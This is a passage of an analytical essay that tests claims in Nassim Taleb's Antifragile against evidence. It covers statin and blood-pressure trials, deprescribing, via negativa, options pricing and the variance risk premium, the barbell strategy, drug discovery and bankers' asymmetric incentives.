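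A newer analysis by Karungi, Stevens and colleagues (2026), *Cardiovascular event rate modifies response to pharmacologic LDL-C lowering in primary prevention*, suggests that the gradient is even flatter. It combined 17 trials of statins and other cholesterol drugs in people with little or no existing artery disease. For each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in artery walls, the risk of a cardiovascular event fell by 36% in populations where 1% had one each year and by 13% where 3% did. The drugs therefore prevented nearly the same number of events in both, 3.6 and 3.9 per 1,000 people a year. The analysis compared whole trials, which differed in their patients and drugs, so the individual records are better evidence about the gradient.

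More recent evidence on harm supports Taleb's reading even less. In *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels*, Reith, Blackwell and colleagues (2026) set aside the known effects on muscle and diabetes and checked 66 other side effects listed on statin labels, using 19 double-blind trials with 123,940 participants. Only four were significantly more common on a statin: two kinds of abnormal liver test, changes in the urine, and swelling from fluid. Abnormal liver tests affected an extra 0.13% of people a year, with no sign of more liver disease. Memory problems, depression and disturbed sleep were not significantly more common.

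This is the kind of proof Taleb asks for. About 62,000 people in these trials took a statin, so a distinctive harm that affected one in a thousand would have produced about 62 cases. A harm that took decades to appear could still have gone undetected, because half the participants had less than four and a half years of follow-up.

Sceptics reasonably question how much statins benefit low-risk people. In *Should people at low risk of cardiovascular disease take a statin?*, Abramson, Rosenberg and colleagues (2013) did not count artery procedures as outcomes, since these depend partly on a doctor's judgement. They calculated that 140 low-risk people must take a statin for five years to prevent one serious coronary event or stroke, and found no significant reduction in deaths. They also objected that manufacturers had funded the trials, and that some trials had excluded people who could not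 tolerate the drug before starting the comparison.

By these figures, if 1,000 low-risk people take the drug for five years, about 7 avoid a serious coronary event or stroke, about 5 more are diagnosed with diabetes, and about 10 more have muscle symptoms. The harms outnumber the benefits, but few people would weigh them all equally, because the extra muscle symptoms are mild and mostly confined to the first year. The diabetes cases are more serious, though most are in people whose blood sugar was already close to the diagnostic threshold. The harm therefore varies between patients, although Taleb assumes it is constant, and a doctor can partly predict who will bear it.

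The most direct test of treating healthy people is STAREE, an Australian trial in 9,971 people aged 70 or over with no cardiovascular disease, diabetes or dementia. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) reported that over about six years, 6.0% of those on atorvastatin had a major cardiovascular event, against 8.3% on placebo. That is one event prevented for every 43 people treated. Taleb cited one event prevented for every 50 high-risk men treated over five years, and called the effect minor. Healthy people of 75 can benefit as much because their age alone puts them at considerable risk.

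But the drug did not significantly extend life free of dementia and disability, which was the trial's other main aim. Of the people taking atorvastatin, 637 died or developed dementia or a lasting disability, compared with 676 of those on placebo. The investigators explain in the American College of Cardiology's *STAREE* (2026) that 80% of deaths had causes other than cardiovascular disease. Taleb's doubts that statins lengthen life have therefore held up better than his doubts that they prevent heart attacks.

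### Mildly raised blood pressure

For blood pressure, Taleb relied on a 2012 Cochrane review, *Pharmacotherapy for mild hypertension*, in which Diao, Wright and colleagues found no evidence that drugs reduced deaths or cardiovascular events in otherwise healthy people. The four trials they reviewed had 8,912 participants, and the results were compatible with anything from 37% fewer deaths to 15% more, which leaves open whether the drugs prevent deaths. The harm was clearer, since about 9 more people in every 100 stopped treatment because of side effects.

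In *Effects of Blood Pressure Reduction in Mild Hypertension*, Sundström, Arima and colleagues (2015) added data from other trials to reach 15,266 participants. Treatment lowered the odds of a stroke by 28% and of death by 22%. Many of the added participants had diabetes, so the result may not apply fully to people whose only problem is a slightly high reading. Still, Taleb's 2018 statement that there was no evidence of benefit was already out of date.

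HOPE-3, a 2016 trial in 12,705 people at intermediate cardiovascular risk, better supports Taleb's severity argument. A pill combining two blood-pressure drugs had no significant benefit overall. It reduced cardiovascular events by roughly a quarter in the third of participants with the highest starting systolic pressure, above about 143 mmHg. The other two-thirds had no measurable benefit, so even a small harm would have left them worse off.

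### Via negativa

If adding things is risky, taking them away may be safer. Taleb calls this approach *via negativa*, after a theological tradition that describes God only by what God is not. In Alexander's summary, anyone who intervenes relies on a theory that the benefits will outweigh the side effects, and because people predict so badly, that theory will probably be wrong. Removing something is a kind of negative intervention, so it is probably good. Nobody is likely to find a medicine as helpful as smoking is harmful, so the priority is to stop people smoking. By the same reasoning, Taleb puts cutting out junk food ahead of adding superfoods, and repealing harmful old laws ahead of passing promising new ones.

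Taleb favors removal because he thinks people know what is wrong more securely than what is right. A single black swan disproves the statement that all swans are white, while no number of white swans can prove it. This is true of universal statements, but "smoking causes lung cancer" is a claim about rates, and researchers established it by comparing large groups of people, as they did for the benefits of statins. The claim about smoking is secure mainly because the effect is so large. In Richard Doll's fifty-year study of British doctors, lifelong smokers died about ten years earlier than men who had never smoked, and those who quit at 30 avoided almost all of that loss. No statin trial has shown a comparable benefit in healthy people. Some added treatments do have effects that large, however. Before doctors had insulin, children with type 1 diabetes usually died within a few years.

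The claim about laws is much weaker, because nobody has a list of old and new laws with their effects. Individual repeals can help or do harm. After Florida stopped requiring most adult motorcyclists to wear helmets in 2000, deaths per registered motorcycle rose.

### Trials of withdrawing medicines

Medicine offers a better test of removal, because doctors can withdraw a drug from some patients at random and compare them with the rest. *The feasibility and effect of deprescribing in older adults on mortality and health* (Page, Clifford and colleagues, 2016) reviewed studies with 34,143 participants, whose average age was about 74. In non-randomised studies of people taking many medicines, the odds of death were 68% lower among those whose doctors had cut back their medicines. In randomised trials the odds were 18% lower, but the difference was not statistically significant (the confidence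 interval ran from 39% lower to 11% higher).

The two results may differ because doctors chose to stop medicines for patients who were doing well and would have lived longer anyway. Claims about the benefits of removing a treatment therefore need as much scrutiny as claims about adding one. The randomised trials suggest that careful withdrawal is usually safe, which is useful to a patient with ten prescriptions, but they do not confirm that it generally prolongs life.

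Evidence on stopping statins is similar. Epocrates, a medical reference service, summarised SAGA/SITE, a randomised trial published in July 2026 in which people aged 75 or over with no history of artery disease stopped taking them. Their LDL cholesterol rose substantially, but cardiovascular events did not become more frequent during follow-up. The investigators recommended deciding case by case rather than routinely stopping or continuing statins. This result seems at odds with STAREE, in which people of similar age benefited from starting a statin. But starting and stopping are different interventions, and protection built up over years of treatment may take time to wear off.

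A guideline summarised in the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Discontinuing Statins for Primary Prevention in Older Adults* suggests stopping statins at the end of life and continuing them in other people over 65. A dying patient has no time to benefit from prevention but can still suffer the side effects. This reverses the severity argument, because the sickest patients have the least to gain. The decision depends on how much a particular treatment can still change, which severity indicates only roughly.

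### Additions that help the healthy

Vaccination is a counterexample to a general preference for removal. It adds something foreign to healthy people, most of whom would not have caught the disease that year, and it eradicated smallpox. Taleb could reply that vaccines work because the body overcompensates for a small stressor, but a vaccine is still an addition.

The history of the smallpox vaccine also shows how to repair the severity argument. The vaccine killed roughly one in a million people who received it for the first time. While smallpox was circulating, the benefit far outweighed that harm. By 1972, when the United States ended routine vaccination, the country had had no cases for more than twenty years, and the same small harm outweighed a benefit close to zero. The people receiving the vaccine were equally healthy in both periods, and only their risk of catching smallpox had changed.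 Severity should therefore be measured by the risk that a treatment removes, which can be high even for someone who feels well.

Sanitation is hard to classify as addition or removal. A sewer is a large, expensive addition to a city that works by removing waste, and chlorine is added to drinking water to remove bacteria. If supporters of *via negativa* may count either as removal, they can redescribe almost any success in the same way, and the rule no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

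Removal is also an intervention and has its own side effects. A patient who abruptly stops taking a benzodiazepine, a common type of sedative, after long use can have seizures. If a forest service stops fighting fires after fifty years, the next fire burns through all the dead wood that has built up. In both cases the earlier intervention has changed the system, so stopping it does not restore the original state. Someone who wants to remove something therefore needs some theory of what it now does, the kind of knowledge that *via negativa* was supposed to make unnecessary.

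### The patient with little to lose

Alexander concludes from the book's logic that very sick people are antifragile and healthy people are fragile, though he does not think Taleb draws this conclusion himself. Suppose a patient with terminal cancer expects to live for two months. An experimental drug that is equally likely to add or subtract one month leaves her average survival at two months. A more drastic drug that is equally likely to kill her at once or add twelve months raises the average to seven. She can lose at most two months, just as an option buyer can lose at most the price of the option. A healthy woman of forty is fragile because an unpredictable drug might take decades from her life and could add very little.

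The dying patient meets even the strict definition of antifragile, which requires a gain from variability and a limit on losses. But her losses are limited only because she has so little left, and nobody would want to be antifragile in that way. Alexander suspects that Taleb avoids the example because he tends to treat "antifragile" as a synonym for "good", when the word only describes someone's exposure to risk. Being antifragile also doesn't settle whether she should take the experimental drug. Two months at home with her family may be worth more to her than an even chance of fourteen months, though Alexander calls the drug "all upside and no downside".

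## Options and the barbell

The dying patient has her option because she is ill, but other people have to buy or find theirs. Whether an option is worth having depends on what it costs. Taleb devotes the fourth part of the book to options and opens it with the story of a philosopher who rented olive presses.

### Thales and the olive presses

Aristotle, in *Politics*, writes that people reproached the philosopher Thales of Miletus for his poverty, which supposedly proved philosophy useless. While it was still winter, Thales could tell from the stars that the next olive harvest would be large. He used the little money he had to pay deposits on all the presses in Miletus and Chios, at a low price. At harvest time everybody suddenly needed a press, and he rented them out on his own terms.

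Taleb thinks Aristotle drew the wrong lesson. The deposits gave Thales the right, but not the obligation, to use the presses, so he did not need to know anything about the harvest. He could have made the same bet year after year until it paid. According to VoxEU, an economics website, finance writers often cite the story as perhaps the first option trade on record.

Taleb is right about the contract, but a small possible loss does not make a bet a good one. Suppose the deposits cost 1 and a large harvest brings in 10. If large harvests come one year in five, a man who pays every year without knowing anything about the stars spends 5 for each 10 he receives. If they come one year in twenty, he spends 20 for each 10. Taleb told his Stanford audience that a wrong guess would have cost Thales nothing, but in Aristotle's version it would have cost him the deposits. Aristotle says these were cheap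 because nobody bid against Thales in winter. He treats the story as a lesson about monopoly, since Thales ended up controlling every press in both places. A forecast, a cheap option and a monopoly would each have helped, and we cannot tell from the story how much each contributed.

### The price of an option

Scott Alexander's review in Astral Codex Ten explains options with oil, and a version with smaller price swings shows why the buyer may not profit from volatility. Oil costs 10, and the right to buy it at 10 next year costs 1. If oil is equally likely to end at 8 or 12, the buyer loses 1 or makes 1, and breaks even on average. If it is equally likely to end at 0 or 20, the buyer loses 1 or makes 9, an average gain of 4. But a seller who expects the larger moves will charge 5, which eliminates the average gain.

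| Price of the option | Average profit if oil ends at 8 or 12 | Average profit if oil ends at 0 or 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +4 |
| 5 | −4 | 0 |

As with the $100 share, wider swings in the oil price help the buyer whatever the option cost, but the buyer makes money only if oil moves more than the seller allowed for.

Alexander's main objection to the book is that its advice makes sense only if antifragile things are systematically underpriced, and he is not sure that Taleb ever addresses this. He doubts that a whole class of financial contracts could stay mispriced forever, and he suspects that fragility and antifragility are priced in ordinary life too. Banks, for example, may pay high salaries partly because they might fire people after a few years. He suggests one possible answer to his objection, which is that option traders may price volatility correctly because that is their job,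 while everybody else underestimates it.

Someone in the Stanford audience asked Taleb who would sell all these options. He replied that "in real life, you don't buy it from anyone", and gave trial and error as an example. He also said that a homeowner with a mortgage already holds a cheap option. The mortgage example is weaker, because lenders can charge a higher interest rate for the right to repay early.

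### What option buyers have earned

Financial options have a seller and a published price, so economists can check whether buyers have made or lost money. Dew-Becker and Giglio (2025), in *The Decline of the Variance Risk Premium*, calculated the returns from buying options on the S&P 500 share index every month and holding them until they expired. They focused on puts, which give the right to sell at a fixed price and so pay out when the market falls. After an adjustment for the options' exposure to the market, buyers lost heavily from 1987 to about 2010. Between 1987 and 2005, the adjusted return divided by its variability was as low as −0.75, a larger loss relative to risk than the gain from owning shares. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025) describes earlier research that also found significantly negative returns, using weekly data and pairs of options that pay out on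 a large move in either direction.

Since about 2010 the adjusted return has been close to zero. For puts, the gains and losses from March 2009 to December 2022 cancelled out, and the ten-year average turned positive at the end of that period, which includes the Covid crash. A put is a bet against the market, so its owner usually loses money while shares are rising. The adjustment removes that part of the loss, so buyers could still have lost money when the adjusted return was zero. Crash protection thus went from expensive to roughly fairly priced, but the advice requires it to be underpriced.

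Harbourfront Technologies' *Is the VRP Still the Same Risk Premium?* (2026) summarises a later version of the study, which extends the data to 2025 and dates the change to around 2012. Dew-Becker and Giglio attribute the change to small investors becoming able to sell options, and to dealers carrying less risk and being able to hedge it more cheaply.

A longer average still favours sellers. *The Reconfiguration Premium* (2026) reports that from July 1998 to November 2025, sellers of insurance against swings in the S&P 500 kept 34% of the variance they had charged for. This figure combines years when the insurance was expensive with years when it was fairly priced, and it is not adjusted for market exposure, so it does not rule out that the premium has since shrunk.

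People with money or a reputation at stake have argued on both sides. Falkenblog's *Taleb Mishandles Fragility* (2012), by Eric Falkenstein, an advocate of low-volatility investing, points to the terrible long-run return of VXX, a security that gains when expected volatility rises. Swedroe's *Volatility Risk Endures*, which draws on researchers at the fund manager Stone Ridge, reports that from January 1990 to September 2014, option prices implied more volatility than actually followed 85% of the time. That frequency does not show that selling options is profitable, because a seller who gains $1 in 85% of months and loses $10 in the rest loses an average of $0.65 a month. But Capstone, which invests in volatility, wrote in *The curious case of the missing volatility risk premium* that the short-term premium has averaged zero since the Covid turmoil.

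Taleb also has an interest, as an adviser to Universa, a fund that sells crash protection. Universa told its investors that this protection returned 3,612% in March 2020. That return is on the small sum spent on options, not a client's whole portfolio, and it excludes what clients had paid in the quiet years. CalPERS, the Californian public pension fund, had grown tired of those payments and dropped its Universa position shortly before the crash. *Tail Risk Management with Puts and Trend Following* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which puts protect best in a sudden crash but renewing them is a persistent cost.

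### Averages and ruin

Taleb's second reply concerns the averages. Taleb and West write that an average payoff must be conditional on there being no "blowup", a loss too large to recover from.

Suppose a fund that sells crash insurance has a 95% chance each year of making 10% and a 5% chance of losing everything. Its average return is 4.5% a year. After twenty years, the average across investors in such funds is 2.4 times the original sum, but 64% of them have nothing left. The average is high only because the other 36% have nearly seven times what they started with. Each investor gets only one of these outcomes, so the average profit is a poor guide to whether anyone should sell crash insurance.

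This is a good argument against selling crash protection, but it does not make buying it profitable. A homeowner expects to lose money on fire insurance and sensibly buys it anyway. If crash protection is like that, its owner pays to survive disorder and does not, on average, gain from it.

Geman, Geman and Taleb (2014) turn the principle into a method in *Tail Risk Constraints and Maximum Entropy*. The investor first sets a loss threshold, the chance of falling below it, and the average loss when that happens. If returns follow a bell curve, these choices also determine the average return. For an investor with a 5% chance of losing at least 10%, an average loss of 15% in those cases implies an overall average gain of 9.7%, while an average loss of 12% implies an overall average loss of 2.1%. With a bell curve, an investor who limits the bad outcomes too tightly therefore gives up the expected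 profit as well.

Geman and colleagues therefore drop the bell curve. They keep the limits on losses and assume maximum uncertainty, measured by entropy, about everything else. They conclude that a portfolio with extreme safety on one side and extreme uncertainty on the other "emerges naturally". In the simplest version, however, they also assume the average return. The mathematics describes what an investor's results could look like once losses are limited, but it cannot show that the uncertain side will be profitable.

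### The barbell

Taleb calls this combination a barbell. Bond traders already used the word for holding short-term and long-term bonds with nothing in between. In his version, an investor might put 90% in very safe assets and 10% in very speculative ones. Starting with 100, the investor has 90 left if the speculative bets fail completely and 120 if they triple. Taleb values the barbell mainly because the investor knows, without a model of the market, that the loss cannot exceed 10%. Someone who puts everything into medium-risk assets relies on an estimate of how risky they are.

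The barbell caps the loss for only one round. An investor who starts with 100, loses the whole speculative part ten times in a row, and restores the 90/10 split after each loss ends up with 35. Getting back to 100 would take six successful rounds in a row. An investor who never refills the speculative part keeps 90 but makes no further bets.

The result also depends on the odds. If each bet either triples or fails, a one-in-three chance of success makes the average result zero. But if the investor rebalances after each bet, one success and two failures turn 100 into 97.2, because a 20% gain does not make up for two 10% losses. The chance of success must be above about 37% for the investor's money to tend to grow over many rounds. Falkenblog argues that the odds are usually worse than investors think, because investors overpay for small chances of huge gains. It reports that penny stocks,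 newly listed companies and distressed assets have all had below-average returns, and it advises against putting even 10% of a portfolio into such bets.

The safe part must also actually be safe. Geman and colleagues give the example of someone who holds 80% in safe assets and so cannot lose more than 20%, but they assume that those assets do not fluctuate. Before 2019, a Lebanese saver might have counted dollars in a Beirut bank as the safe 90%. Even in more stable countries, if default or inflation takes a fifth of the safe part's value, 90 becomes 72. That loss of 18 is larger than the 10 held in the speculative part.

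### Careers and Seneca

Taleb also applies the barbell to work. A writer can take a secure, undemanding job and write in the evenings without worrying about sales. If the book fails, the writer loses only the time spent on it. This works because writing needs little capital and fits into spare time, but a surgeon or a concert pianist cannot train that way. The job also has to be as secure as it looks, and John's bank job was not.

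Taleb's most unusual barbell is the Stoic philosopher Seneca's attitude toward his wealth. Seneca was one of the richest men in Rome. According to Astral Codex Ten, Taleb says Seneca trained himself not to mind losing his fortune but remained free to enjoy it, so his feelings had the payoff of an option, with little downside and plenty of upside. This is Taleb's explanation for why Seneca kept making money, even though readers often take Stoics to be indifferent to both success and failure.

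This is a clever reading, and the training may well make a loss easier to bear, but it doesn't limit the loss itself. Seneca had grown rich at the court of Nero, where wealth attracted enemies. He tried to return his fortune and withdraw from public life, but Nero refused, and in AD 65 ordered him to kill himself.

### Trial and error

The options Taleb cares about most have no seller. Someone who tinkers risks a little on each attempt, drops the failures and keeps whatever works. Taleb prefers to call trial and error "trial with small error", since the method fails if one mistake can be fatal. In a simulation he describes, a person with a convex payoff and no idea where he was going did much better than an intelligent person with a clear direction and no convexity. He concludes that convexity matters far more than knowledge.

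The result depends on the payoffs he gave the two people. Suppose an attempt costs 1 and has a one-in-ten chance of producing something worth 15. The tinkerer makes 0.5 per attempt on average. A researcher whose theory doubles both the chance of success and the cost makes 1. If the theory triples the cost instead, the researcher only breaks even on average. Both can abandon failures, so both hold an option. Knowledge is worth having when the expected gain from better odds exceeds the added cost.

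Taleb conceded something like this when an audience member suggested that discovery mixes knowledge and luck. Two researchers found the bacterium that causes stomach ulcers after leaving cultures in the laboratory over a holiday. Taleb said the delay was luck, but the researchers had put the cultures there on purpose.

### Drug discovery

Medicine provides the book's main evidence that tinkering beats directed research. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Taleb writes that twenty years of screening more than 144,000 plant extracts, from about 15,000 species, produced no approved cancer drug. The vinca alkaloids, an important group of plant-derived cancer drugs, came from a chance discovery in the 1950s.

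The screening was a poor example of directed research, because testing extracts one after another, with no theory of which should work, is trial and error on a huge scale. The twenty-year cut-off also leaves out its successes. The description fits the US National Cancer Institute's programme, which began in 1960. Its collectors sampled the bark of the Pacific yew in 1962, which led to paclitaxel, one of the most widely used cancer drugs after its approval in 1992. Taleb could have cited paclitaxel in support of his own argument, since the programme produced thousands of cheap failures and one enormous success.

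He also writes that about three of 46 drugs with significant sales, or 6.5%, had anything to do with federal funding. Later studies show that the share depends heavily on what counts as a link to public funding. Bhaven Sampat and Frank Lichtenberg examined drugs approved in the United States between 1988 and 2005. About 9% had a patent from publicly funded research, but 48% had a patent that cited such research. Ekaterina Galkina Cleary and colleagues looked for publicly funded papers on each drug or the molecule it acts on, and found them for all 210 new drugs approved from 2010 to 2016. More than 90% of the funding had gone to research on the target molecules rather than the drugs.

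"Anything to do with" is therefore wrong, though a link to a publicly funded paper does not prove that a drug depended on it. These studies also do not compare tinkering with directed research, because a company can follow a theory and a university can tinker. Two studies of how chemists found the first drug of each new type come closer. David Swinney and Jason Anthony looked at approvals from 1999 to 2008. They traced 28 small-molecule drugs to screening for a visible effect in cells or animals and 17 to work on a chosen target, which favors Taleb's view. Jörg Eder and colleagues extended the period to 2013, included drugs made from proteins and classified the discoveries differently. They credited 78 of 113 drugs to work on a target. Both approaches produce important drugs, and which one produces more depends partly on how researchers classify the discoveries.

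Errors in drug development have also become expensive. A questioner at Stanford said a new drug costs about a billion dollars on average. Taleb answered that companies need many trials and have forgotten how much they owe to luck. But a company that tests a failed drug on thousands of patients can lose hundreds of millions of dollars, and the patients bear some of the risk, whereas a chemist whose new dye fails in a dish loses an afternoon's work.

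### Options at other people's expense

A convex payoff is easy to get if somebody else bears the losses. Taleb's favourite case is the banker who earns bonuses in good years and returns nothing after a disaster. In his 2011 essay, he called this a "free option" and wrote that company managers had earned trillions in a decade while retirees lost trillions.

Suppose a manager receives 10% of each year's profit. A cautious strategy makes 10 a year for ten years, and a risky one makes 20 a year for nine years and then loses 200.

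| Strategy | Ten-year result before bonuses | Manager's bonuses | Left for the owners | Manager's total if also charged 10% of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | +100 | 10 | +90 | 10 |
| Risky | −20 | 18 | −38 | −2 |

The manager does better by choosing the strategy that ruins the owners. If the bank then needs a bailout, taxpayers bear part of the loss. Taleb's "skin in the game" rule is that nobody should put others at risk without risking harm themselves. In the table, the manager would choose the other strategy if charged a tenth of the losses. Taleb's model is the Babylonian code of Hammurabi, which put a builder to death if a house collapsed and killed its owner. The builder knows more than any inspector about what is hidden in the foundations. Taleb accepts limited liability when it protects people who experiment, but not when it lets them pass their losses to society.

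Evidence from the 2008 crisis supports his complaint better than his remedy. Lucian Bebchuk and colleagues calculated that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives took out about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman Brothers, in bonuses and share sales, though both banks collapsed. But Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found that banks whose chief executives had more of their own wealth in the bank's shares did no better in the crisis. Those executives had plenty to lose and apparently did not see the danger. Penalties can discourage people from hiding risks they know about without helping them see the ones they have missed.

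In 2013, Taleb contrasted the banks with California, where he said start-ups lose small sums and nobody bails them out. In 2023, regulators guaranteed every deposit at the failed Silicon Valley Bank, including the uninsured cash of many start-ups.

### Runciman's objection

David Runciman, a political scientist at Cambridge, reviewed the book for the *Guardian* in 2012. He agreed that the world is fragile and exposed to extreme shocks, but he thought antifragility was antisocial and not a solution. He also disputed Taleb's view that government debt is a form of fragility.

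In *Letter to the Editor of the Guardian Book Review Section*, Taleb replied that Runciman had barely skimmed the book. He said Runciman had missed the contrast between cab drivers and people with a steady salary by comparing the drivers with stockbrokers, whose careers are volatile. He also said Runciman had overlooked convexity, the book's central idea, which it mentions, along with related concepts, 607 times.

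The point about stockbrokers is fair, but the letter does not answer the charge that antifragility is antisocial. The book's best answer is skin in the game, the rule that people must not gain by shifting their losses onto others. That rule does not help people who cannot afford an option. Someone with $100,000 in savings can risk $10,000 on a new business and keep the rest safe, but someone with no savings has nothing to fall back on. Taleb told the Stanford audience that most entrepreneurs fail and that society benefits from their attempts. He said it should therefore honour them like fallen soldiers and bail them out instead of rotten corporations.

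Public insurance can supply the missing safe part. In 2002 France began to let unemployed people who started a business keep their claim to benefits if it failed. Johan Hombert and colleagues found that many more people started firms as a result, and that the new firms were about as likely to survive as earlier ones.
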